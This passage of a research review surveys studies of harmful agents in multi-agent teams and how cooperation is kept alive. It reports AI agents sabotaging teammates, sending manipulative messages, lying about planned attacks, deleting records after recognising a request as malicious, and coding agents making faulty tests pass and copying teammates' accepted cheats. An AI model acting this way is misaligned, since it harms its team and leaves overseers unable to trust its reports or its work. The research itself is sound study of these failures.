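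In larger teams, a harmful teammate can do more damage than a missing one. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that trained StarCraft teams lost heavily when one member was a "traitor", in battles that they otherwise always won. In a battle of eleven soldiers a side, teams trained with one of the two methods tested still won occasionally. Yet ten trained soldiers without a traitor beat eleven computer-controlled ones almost every time. The comparison is not exact, since the ten had trained as a team of ten, but it suggests that the traitor actively harmed its team.

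In *On the Robustness*, the attacker could train against the team and, to create the false observations, inspect the unit's neural network. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested attackers with less access in StarCraft, a simulated warehouse and a food-gathering game. Its main attack remained strong when it affected at least half of the agents. For a second kind of attack, choosing the targets carefully instead of at random lowered the teams' results by a further 6 to 12 percent on average. One member can ruin a small, tightly matched team, but the 2020 result does not mean that any attacker can do so through any member.

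Researchers also train teams to withstand such attacks. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares defences on StarCraft teams using attackers from separate training runs, so a team that had learned to beat only one particular attacker would do badly.

### Misleading teammates while they learn

A unit that hides in a battle makes its team lose only that battle, whereas an agent that distorts what its teammates learn can make them work for the wrong goal from then on. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that a single agent can do this to a whole network.

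In the method they studied, each agent sees only its own reward but tries to maximise the average reward of the team. Agents learn about the rest of the team by exchanging estimates:

1. Each agent adjusts its estimates of the team's reward and of the value of each state, using the reward it has just received.
2. It sends the estimates to its neighbours.
3. It replaces its own estimates with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.
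4. It adjusts its policy to do well according to the result.

If every agent follows these steps, they all end up with the same estimates, which reflect everyone's rewards. The harmful agent doesn't average in the others' estimates but keeps sending out its own.

Suppose three honest agents start with an estimate of 2, and a fourth always reports 10. In each round, the honest agents replace their estimates with the average of all four. Their estimates rise to 4, then 5.5, then about 6.6, closing a quarter of the remaining gap each time. After ten rounds they are at about 9.55. Because the fourth agent never changes its estimate, all four can agree only on 10.

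Real learners also keep adjusting to their own rewards, which pulls them back towards the truth. But these adjustments shrink during training, while the averaging continues at full strength. Figura and colleagues showed that the honest agents' estimates therefore converge to values that depend only on the harmful agent's reward. The honest agents then choose policies that serve the harmful agent's objective instead of the team's. The harmful agent can also make up the rewards it reports.

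The proof covers one harmful agent in a sufficiently connected network, with estimates of a simple mathematical form. It holds for any number of honest agents, so adding more of them doesn't let the group override an agent that ignores the others. Later that year, *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) presented a version designed to be resilient.

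Agents can also learn to mislead without anyone designing the attack. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a self-interested agent, rewarded only for its own success, alongside a cooperative team that shared its communication channel. The cooperative agents had learned to act on the messages they received. The self-interested agent learned to send manipulative messages and did much better than they did. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) has since applied the power penalty to communication.

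### Faulty members in language-model teams

Teams of language-model agents usually divide a task among roles, and each agent builds on the work it receives from others. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures how much one bad member lowers such a team's performance. It tests six existing systems, running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, on four kinds of task: programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging the quality of texts.

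In each test, one agent was faulty and the others did not know it. Huang and colleagues either gave the agent instructions to make mistakes that its teammates would not easily notice, or inserted mistakes into its messages. The average loss depended on the structure of the team:

- **Linear teams**, in which each agent passes its work to the next, lost 23.7 percent.
- **Flat teams**, in which all agents talk to one another, lost 10.5 percent.
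- **Hierarchical teams**, in which one agent oversees others that also talk to one another, lost 5.5 percent.

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchy to the overseer seeing several versions of the same answer. In one of their hierarchical systems, for example, a judge heard two debaters, only one of which was faulty. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote all the code. The advantage may therefore come more from having a second worker than from having an overseer.

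The systems also did different mixes of tasks, which could have made hierarchy look better than it is. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, while one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat systems did only programming. A faulty agent caused the largest average loss in programming, at 22.6 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for arithmetic, 5.4 percent for judging texts and 4.7 percent for translation.

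The loss also depended on the faulty agent's role. Huang and colleagues tested two systems with the fault either in an agent that gave instructions or in one that carried out the work. The programming score was lower when the fault was in the instructing agent, by 4 points in one system and about 5 in the other.

Obvious mistakes did less harm than subtle ones. Agents noticed broken syntax more readily than code that ran but did the wrong thing. Three systems did better when 60 percent of the lines in a message were wrong than when 40 percent were, because at 60 percent the agents asked for corrections. Some teams improved after Huang and colleagues inserted an obvious error, because the programmer, when asked to fix it, also corrected an older mistake. But a written assurance that an error had been fixed could persuade teammates to accept code that was still wrong.

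### Recovery through checking, and its cost

Huang and colleagues then added two kinds of checking. They told the members to challenge one another's work, and they added an inspector that read every message and corrected errors before passing it on. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that a three-agent linear team solved:

| Condition | No added checking | Members challenge | Inspector | Both |
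|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Agent told to make mistakes | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Mistakes inserted into its messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With both kinds of checking, the team recovered 96 percent of what it had lost to the agent told to make mistakes. The checking did not lower the team's score when no agent was faulty. The honest agents evidently could find most of the errors but did not look for them until Huang and colleagues made checking part of their job.

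These scores leave out the extra computation. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial data-analysis system built by their company, Isotopes AI, in which critic agents can veto plans, code and results and send them back for another attempt. Over 522 sessions with real users, the system caught more than 90 percent of its internal errors before a user saw them, with a computational overhead of 38.6 percent. Those were ordinary errors, and an agent deliberately trying to get past the critics might succeed more often.

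The inspector in the programming team was honest in every test. Because it can rewrite every message, it has great power, in Li and Dennis's sense, over its teammates. A harmful inspector could do more damage than the faulty programmer it was supposed to catch.

### Sabotage in ten models' teams

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of attacks on teams with tools for actions such as posting an article or deleting records. The benchmark has 300 cases in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and each team has four specialised agents. In 50 cases, one agent is "Byzantine", computer scientists' term for a participant that may behave in any way. This agent gives false or contradictory answers, misuses its tools or fills the conversation with noise.

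Kavathekar and colleagues ran ten models in three arrangements. Averaging their results over the models gives the share of these cases in which the harmful action succeeded:

| How the team worked | Average | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead agent assigned the work | 44% | 20% | 60% |
| Agents took turns in a fixed order | 47% | 26% | 66% |
| Each agent chose who went next | 47% | 28% | 70% |

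The lead agent made little difference here, unlike in Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams. A lead that hands out separate tasks does not automatically get a second answer to each one to compare with the first. Kavathekar and colleagues also warn that the lead is a single point of failure.

When the attack failed, the team had usually gone along with the harmful task but been unable to complete it. It had hardly ever refused. In another case from the benchmark, an agent recognised that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious, and then deleted them. More capable agents would complete more of what they attempt, so without better judgement they could do more harm.

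Teams with several colluding members had lower attack rates, at most 16 percent in all but one combination of model and arrangement. Often one colluding member did its part of the harm and another did not, which lowered the score, so the lower rates do not show that colluding agents are less dangerous than a lone saboteur. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and a language model judged many of the outcomes, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

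### A liar among honest scouts

Agents often rely on others for facts they cannot check. In its August 2026 study, Anthropic tested whether its models would notice that one source was lying. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered for the decision, and because the scouts' reports overlapped, its reports eventually contradicted those of honest scouts. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

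Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. The first is to trust every scout and average all the reports. The second is to ignore a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62.

The scouts followed a script. A liar that adapted to the listener could tell the truth until an important decision came up, or lie only about facts that no other scout could see. Overlapping reports would then give much less protection.

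Making agents more suspicious is risky, because the one agent that disagrees with the rest may be right. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that dismissed every lone dissenter would resist the lying scout but do even worse in these groups.

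### When every agent may deceive

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied deception in a game that combined a shared resource with open conflict. Twenty agents running GPT-5-mini built up industry, green energy and military forces, and could attack neighbours to take their industry. Polluting industry and military forces used up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out within 40 turns, everyone lost.

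In most runs, agents announced each turn whether they would attack next and whom. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these announcements with what the agents then did. They found that 44 percent were false when agents had no permission to lie, rising to 65 percent when the prompt allowed lying. In most false announcements, the agent threatened an attack and then either did not attack or attacked a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2 percent of cases.

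The 44 percent figure probably overstates how often the agents meant to deceive. Bhandary and colleagues counted any mismatch as a lie, but an agent may honestly plan an attack and then drop it when its target grows stronger. The increase after permission is better evidence of deliberate deception, since the same ambiguity existed in both conditions.

When agents were allowed to lie, more of the biosphere was left at the end and more agents survived. Among agents with no record of one another's honesty, the share of the biosphere left rose from 40 to 46 percent, and the share of agents that survived rose from 26 to 40 percent. Among agents with such a record, these shares rose from 54 to 61 percent and from 32 to 47 percent. The number of attacks also rose slightly.

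Bhandary and colleagues also deceived the agents by telling them that green energy could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the loss. The researchers never ran the game without this false claim, so they could not measure how much damage it did.

The agents in each run were all rivals and had the same permission to lie, so we can learn little from the results about one deceiver in a team that trusts it, like the one in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' apple-and-cleaning game.

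## How one agent's conduct spreads to others

A harmful agent can do lasting damage if other agents start to behave like it. This can happen between tasks, when users switch to whichever kind of agent seems to earn the most, or during a task, when an agent copies what it sees a teammate do.

### Copying the settings that pay

Willis and colleagues simulated users copying each other's assistant settings, using collective and selfish strategies written by three small models. Each of 512 users had an assistant with two settings, its model and its attitude. In each generation, every assistant played four games in random groups. Each user then looked at one other user, picked at random, and either copied both settings or kept their own. A user who copied got a new strategy written under the copied settings, because people rarely know exactly what someone else's assistant does. Very rarely, settings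 changed at random.

The probability that user *i* copies user *j* is

1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*πⱼ* − *πᵢ*))),

where *πᵢ* and *πⱼ* are the two users' payoffs on a scale from 0, the lowest a player could get, to 1, the highest. The number *β* sets how strongly users respond to payoffs, and Willis and colleagues set it to 1.

In the public goods game with three permanent contributors and one permanent defector, each contributor gets 1.5 units per round and the defector gets 2.5. Payoffs in this game can range from 0.5 to 2.5, so on a scale from 0 to 1, the defector scores 1 and each contributor scores 0.5. A contributor who compares itself with the defector copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62 percent, while a defector who compares itself with a contributor copies it with probability 38 percent. This bias toward defection is small in a single step, but it could accumulate over the simulation's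 2,000 generations.

The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. The score measures the groups' total payoff from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Score, groups of 4 | Score, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 0.91 | 0.15 |

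If payoffs had no influence, about half the users would be collective. In groups of 64, copying drove that share far below half in every game, and the groups lost most of what they could have earned.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some of them consist only of collective users. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four is entirely collective, but almost no groups of 64 are. Four permanent contributors score 0.75 each in the public goods game, while four permanent defectors score 0.25 each, so a defector who looks at one of the contributors has a 62 percent chance of copying it.

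Lucky groupings are probably not the whole explanation. They should have mattered less when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, yet the results barely changed. Many of the strategies also responded to what others did. In a group of four, one player's defection is a third of what each of the others sees, so it can lead them to stop cooperating.

In the common-pool game with groups of four, the choice of model mattered more than the choice between collective and selfish attitudes. Gemini ended up with 84 percent of users, split almost evenly between collective and selfish strategies. Its selfish strategies managed the stock well in small groups. When users responded more strongly to payoffs, the score rose further, even though fewer of them were collective.

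The simulation assumes that users know one another's payoffs, care only about payoffs and can switch without penalty. It shows the direction in which copying shifts their behaviour, but cannot predict how far or how fast real users would change.

### Whom users compare themselves with

Huynh and colleagues applied the same copying rule to their six-player collective-risk game. Everyone in a group faces the same disaster, so an agent that contributes less than the others has an expected payoff at least as high as theirs, even if it caused the group to fail.

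In a population of six users, all at one table, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually skipped its last payment. When the risk of disaster was 90 percent, the resulting groups met their target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if users had picked a model at random. In a population of 30 users mixed over many tables, the comparison also included users of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at successful tables. Copying then favoured Gemini, which pays exactly its fair share, at risks of 50 and 90 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, copying favoured Qwen in both populations.

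A larger population helped here, whereas larger groups did harm in the simulation by Willis and colleagues. These results are compatible because each group here still had six players when the population grew. But Gemini's success depended on strong selection, meaning that players were very likely to copy those with higher payoffs. Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs in units of the game, so a lead of five units out of 40 made copying 99 percent likely. A different model won when they weakened this response or removed one of the competing models.

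In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents decide how much to give one another, with each gift doubling in value. After each of ten generations, the richer half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Generosity grew among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but not among GPT-4o agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that this design doesn't rule out another explanation, that new strategies drifted in one direction regardless of which agents survived.

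### A cheat in the shared record

Agents can copy one another within minutes during a task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the answer the test expected.

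Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and fixed the plan for each experiment in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it played, and 16,129 of these ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

Seven percent of Luna agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. When that record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

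These figures come from live teams and do not prove that one cheat caused the next. Some problems may simply tempt more agents, which would produce more cheats both in the record and afterwards. Vaid therefore planted the records. Agents in different conditions got the same problems and nearly identical records, which differed in one chosen feature, such as the number of cheats or the label on a cheat. A difference in behaviour larger than chance must then come from that feature. The table shows how many agents cheated:

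| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44 percent cheating rate without any example seems to come from a single sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without reading it.

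All 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents that saw an accepted cheat reported that the test was wrong instead of copying the cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite order among models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They showed agents code from a teammate that had learned to cheat in training, and copying rates ranged from almost zero for GPT-5.5 to about 85 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. It is therefore too early to conclude that one company's models are immune. The two studies involved different kinds of cheats, and a model may also fail to copy a cheat because it does not see how the cheat works.

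### Why rejection protected so little

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An "accepted" label works as permission, and the cheat itself supplies a method. Rejection removes the permission but leaves the working code visible, next to honest code that failed. The method alone had some effect even on lone agents. Showing them a cheat as an anonymous snippet raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

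An honest teammate's warning in the team chat worked well only if it came before the system accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted it. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests.

### From neighbour to neighbour, and to the next task

Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents to see how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the rest rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 percent three rounds later. When they posted warnings, cheating among the rest was 12 percent in that later round.

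Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This is weaker causal evidence than the planted records, because Vaid chose where to place the first cheater but not who cheated later. Agents with cheating neighbours may have differed from the others in other ways. Seeing honest code fail also led some agents to cheat. In a separate test, 14 percent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty record.

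Whether agents carried the habit over to a new problem depended on what they could still read. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39 percent compared with 32 percent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

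The models' weights never changed during these experiments, so anything that carried over had to be in the text the agent was given. A cheat that entered a later model's training data could have a more lasting effect, but Vaid leaves this question open.

### Habits that resist copying

Agents do not imitate everything they see. In Huynh and colleagues' game, four of the five models paid close to their fair share of 20 units whether the risk of disaster was 10 percent or 100 percent. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk, although paying could only cost them money. An agent with such a fixed habit might keep cooperating among selfish teammates.

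The models did respond to their partners, but mostly not by copying them. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners who either never paid or always paid the maximum. The table shows the average number of units the model paid before the group had met its target or could no longer reach it, which took five to seven rounds:

| Model | Partners never pay | Partners pay the maximum |
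|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Only Claude Haiku's behavior was consistent with imitation, contributing less among free riders and more among generous partners. The other four contributed more when their partners contributed nothing, although small differences may only reflect the extra round or two.

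In Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna copied cheats in nearly every case, but here it gave least when its partners gave most. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that a cheat shows an agent how to pass a test it could not pass honestly, whereas a partner's small payment only shows an option the agent already had.

### When cooperation spreads

Good conduct can spread too. The Qwen agent, for example, contributed nothing among other Qwen agents but did its part among four Claude agents. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this effect on purpose. In their game, a team of five discusses and then votes on whether to cooperate with another team or betray it. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-14B, to argue for cooperation and put it with four copies that lacked this training. The team then cooperated in 62 percent of rounds, up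 from 25 percent.

The trained agent raised cooperation mainly through its arguments. When it could announce its vote but give no reasons, cooperation fell to 38 percent. The effect also depended on the scenario used to present the game. In one set of runs, a single trained agent raised cooperation from 38 to 80 percent when the teams were sharing computing power, but only from 32 to 36 percent when they were setting trade policy.

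After Hsing and colleagues replaced three of the trained agents with untrained ones, cooperation fell from 100 to 82.5 percent, still far above the original level. But the remaining agents could see the previous round's outcome, so they may have been continuing a successful run rather than following a norm they had adopted.

Steadfast cooperators can also make other agents less cooperative. *SODE* (2026) reports that adding them increased cooperation among agents running reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but reduced it among agents running ordinary instruction-following models. When Hsing and colleagues trained an agent to argue for betrayal instead of cooperation, adding it to a team of Llama agents cut cooperation from 62 to 13 percent.

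## Which rules and incentives keep a shared resource alive

A lasting remedy has to make restraint worthwhile or overuse difficult. Otherwise, users who copy the highest earners will replace the agents that hold back. Researchers have tried changing what agents learn from, giving them information that helps them take turns, and adding institutions such as contracts, fines and elections.

### Agents that dislike inequality

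Hughes and colleagues, whose selfish agents did badly in the apple game, tried to fix the problem in 2018 by giving agents a dislike of unequal rewards. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people. If *r₁* to *rₙ* are the agents' recent rewards, agent *i* learns from

*rᵢ* − *α*/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − *β*/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0),

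where the sums run over the other agents. The weight *α* measures envy of those who have more, and *β* measures guilt towards those who have less. Suppose one of five agents has collected 30 apples and the others 10 each. Guilt lowers the first agent's reward by 20*β*, and envy lowers each of the others' by 5*α*.

Guilt restrains the greedy agent directly, so it works only if enough agents have it. Envy gives the others a reason to fine the greedy agent with the beam, so a few envious agents can restrain a whole group. However, both terms are zero when everyone overharvests equally, and the selfish agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained came very close to that.

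### How much reward agents must share

Reward exchange deals with that case by giving every agent a stake in the others' harvests. Each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its own reward *Rᵢ* and divides the rest equally among the others. It therefore ends up with

*R′ᵢ* = *sRᵢ* + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × Σ*Rⱼ*,

where the sum again runs over the other agents. If *s* is 1, agents are purely selfish. If *s* is 1/*n*, they all have the same reward.

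In the earlier example of the last apple in a patch, leaving it brings each of the twelve agents half an apple on average. Sharing rewards doesn't change that amount, because each agent gives away as much as it receives. An agent that eats the last apple keeps only a fraction *s* of it and gives away the rest, so it does better by leaving the apple when *s* is below one half.

In their 2025 study of the apple game, Willis and colleagues estimated the "self-interest level", the largest share that agents can keep while each still does better by cooperating, whatever the others do. They started with seven agents that had already learned to overharvest, then lowered *s* in steps. The table shows the group's average reward over five training runs:

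| Share each agent keeps | Group's total reward |
|---|---|
| 46% | 208 |
| 33% | 295 |
| 29% | 540 |
| 25% | 510 |
| 22% | 524 |

The self-interest level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33, so agents had to give away about 70 percent of their rewards. At 0.29, an agent's own apple still counts 2.5 times as much as an apple another agent eats. Agents that had never belonged to a greedy group learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their rewards.

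In a game where agents must clean a river before apples will grow, the level was between 0.25 and 0.29. One agent cleaned full-time, ate no apples, and got its reward from its share of the others' harvest. Reward exchange did not improve results in a third game, about mushrooms, because each agent already benefited individually from cooperating.

Agents need not share all rewards equally. In both apple games, they did best at the self-interest level rather than with one common reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily which actions helped when its own results count for more. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) also found that populations could earn over 30 percent more when agents gave some weight to their own or their team's rewards than when everyone's interests were fully aligned.

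Reward exchange requires someone to measure each agent's reward and carry out the transfers. The self-interest level also assumes that every agent takes part. An agent that withdrew would again earn more by being greedy.

### Agents that choose how much to share

A designer who uses reward exchange has to find the right share. With D3C, the method of Gemp and colleagues, agents look for it themselves while they learn:

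1. Each agent starts by keeping 99 percent of its reward and divides the rest among the others.
2. It tries a small random change to this split for a random number of training steps.
3. If its results get worse during the trial, it moves the split in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it leaves the split alone.

Gemp and colleagues derived the rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy. Each agent can estimate its part of this bound from its own recent results, and the estimate rises when those results get worse.

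One test of D3C has four drivers who can each take either of two routes. If they split evenly, each needs 65 minutes. Adding a shortcut gives every driver a reason to use the same roads, but when all four do, each needs 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. Ordinary learners settled on 80 minutes, while D3C agents got close to 65 on average. In a river-cleaning game with five agents, D3C raised both the group's total reward and individual rewards compared with selfish training. The D3C agents took turns cleaning, whereas among agents trained only to maximise the total, two always cleaned while the other three ate.

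Gemp and colleagues avoided a central coordinator because it would have to collect everyone's preferences again whenever they changed, and because the whole system would fail if the coordinator did. But agents still have to tell one another their rewards, and a false report would mislead the rest. An agent could also give away none of its own reward and receive a share of the others' rewards.

According to Gemp and colleagues, a theorem in economics rules out any such scheme that guarantees all four of these properties: it achieves the best total result, needs no outside money, benefits everyone who joins, and gives no one a reason to deviate. Of these, D3C guarantees only that it needs no outside money.

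### A calendar for taking turns

Agents can also preserve a stock without any change to their rewards if they have a way to take turns. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) trained up to 64 PPO agents in a simulated fishery. Each agent saw only its own previous effort and reward, though in some runs it also saw a number, unrelated to the fish, that cycled through a fixed sequence like the days of the week.

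When four agents shared a signal with four numbers, two learned to fish on the first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step, at about 40 percent of full effort. When two agents shared a signal with three numbers, they took turns fishing on the first two and both rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover.

With the signal, the stock survived in a range of conditions that was 46 percent wider on average. In groups of 32 and 64, only agents with the signal preserved a stock that would have collapsed under full fishing. The total reward rose by 258 percent on average, but this figure includes cases where the groups without a signal quickly ran out of fish. When fish were plentiful, the gain was below 10 percent. The sequence did not have to match the number of agents, but the method depended on the learning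 algorithm. When Danassis and colleagues tried a second algorithm, the agents never preserved the stock, with or without the signal.

A common number had the opposite effect on some of the language-model agents choosing between two servers, because copies of the same model all reacted to it in the same way. The fishers trained separately, so each could learn its own response.

Nobody enforces these turns. An agent that fished out of turn would keep its catch, and the others could not identify that agent because they see neither its catch nor the size of the stock.

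### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

Language-model agents can read a rule before they act, so designers can also offer them formal agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements using six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in four games with two or three players. None of the games has a stock that regrows. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points.

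One of the games is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The arrangements change this game as follows:

- Repetition: after each round, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent. Two players who always cooperate earn 10 points each on average. A player who defects at once and then faces permanent defection can expect only 3 + 4 = 7.
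- Reputation: players get a new partner each round and can see how that partner behaved before.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose for them. Its published plan might be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Nobody can then exploit a player who delegates.
- Contract: players can agree on payments. If a lone defector owes its partner 2 points, it ends with 1 and the partner with 2, so cooperating pays whatever the other player does.

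The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the gap between universal defection and full cooperation the groups closed:

| Arrangement | Who must enforce it | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | Nobody | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | Keeper of an accurate record | 32% | – |
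| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | Keeper of an accurate record | 23% | – |
| Mediation | Mediator that keeps to its plan | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | Someone who can collect payments | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned most. In the earlier simulations of assistant settings, such copying spread selfish strategies, especially in large groups. Here, it increased cooperation because the arrangements had made cooperation more rewarding. However, the groups were very small.

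In theory, selfish players can sustain full cooperation at equilibrium under every arrangement except the simpler reputation system. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the differences in the table come from how the models behaved. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when delegating would have benefited them, which made mediation less effective.

Reputation did worst, and agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that when partners keep changing, a few uncooperative agents may be enough to spoil cooperation for everyone, because the others have to judge correctly who was at fault in each dispute.

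### Reputation with a choice of partners

A reputation system worked much better in Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents met in pairs. After each meeting, they assessed their partner in writing, with a score from −1 to 1. They could also pass on gossip and decide whether to deal with that partner again.

With this system, cooperation reached 93 percent in a prisoner's dilemma, 85 percent in a voluntary energy-saving programme and 98 percent in an investment game. Without it, the rates were 9, 19 and 17 percent. Removing only the gossip lowered cooperation by at most 4 percentage points, while removing the assessments but keeping the gossip cut it to 46, 29 and 26 percent. About 90 percent of the gossip in the energy programme was positive.

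The system needs no central enforcer because agents isolate defectors by refusing to deal with them. In CoopEval, agents could not refuse a partner, which may explain much of the difference. Ren and colleagues also gave some of their agents a preference for the common good.

Refusing to deal with a defector would not protect a shared lake, because the defector could keep fishing. Reputation could help protect the lake only if the group used it to decide whom to fine or whose access to cut off.

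### Paying to punish

Fines create another dilemma, because whoever imposes one usually loses something while everyone benefits. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would impose fines at their own expense. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game, each with 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. Each round, agents first chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group got 20 more tokens, and could spend one token to give another member one or take three away from them.

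If all seven agents are in one group, a contributor gets back only 1.6/7, or 0.23, of each token, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. If the other six each spent one token on punishment, the free rider would lose 18 tokens. Even light punishment is therefore enough to make free riding unprofitable if everyone joins in, but each member would prefer to leave the punishing to the others.

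| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Agents that gave 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment had contributed 18.3 on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every language model preferred to reward.

The bottom three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Two of them, o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, had only one run each. In their written explanations, o1-mini agents argued that nobody could punish them in the group without sanctions, so contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. That is correct for a single round, but it ignores how a group's behaviour develops over 15 rounds. The more cooperative agents wrote about raising the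 group's earnings and influencing what others would do.

However, models can also free-ride without reasoning. In CoopEval, newer models without reasoning almost always defected when they played only once. Those models were told to maximise their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal.

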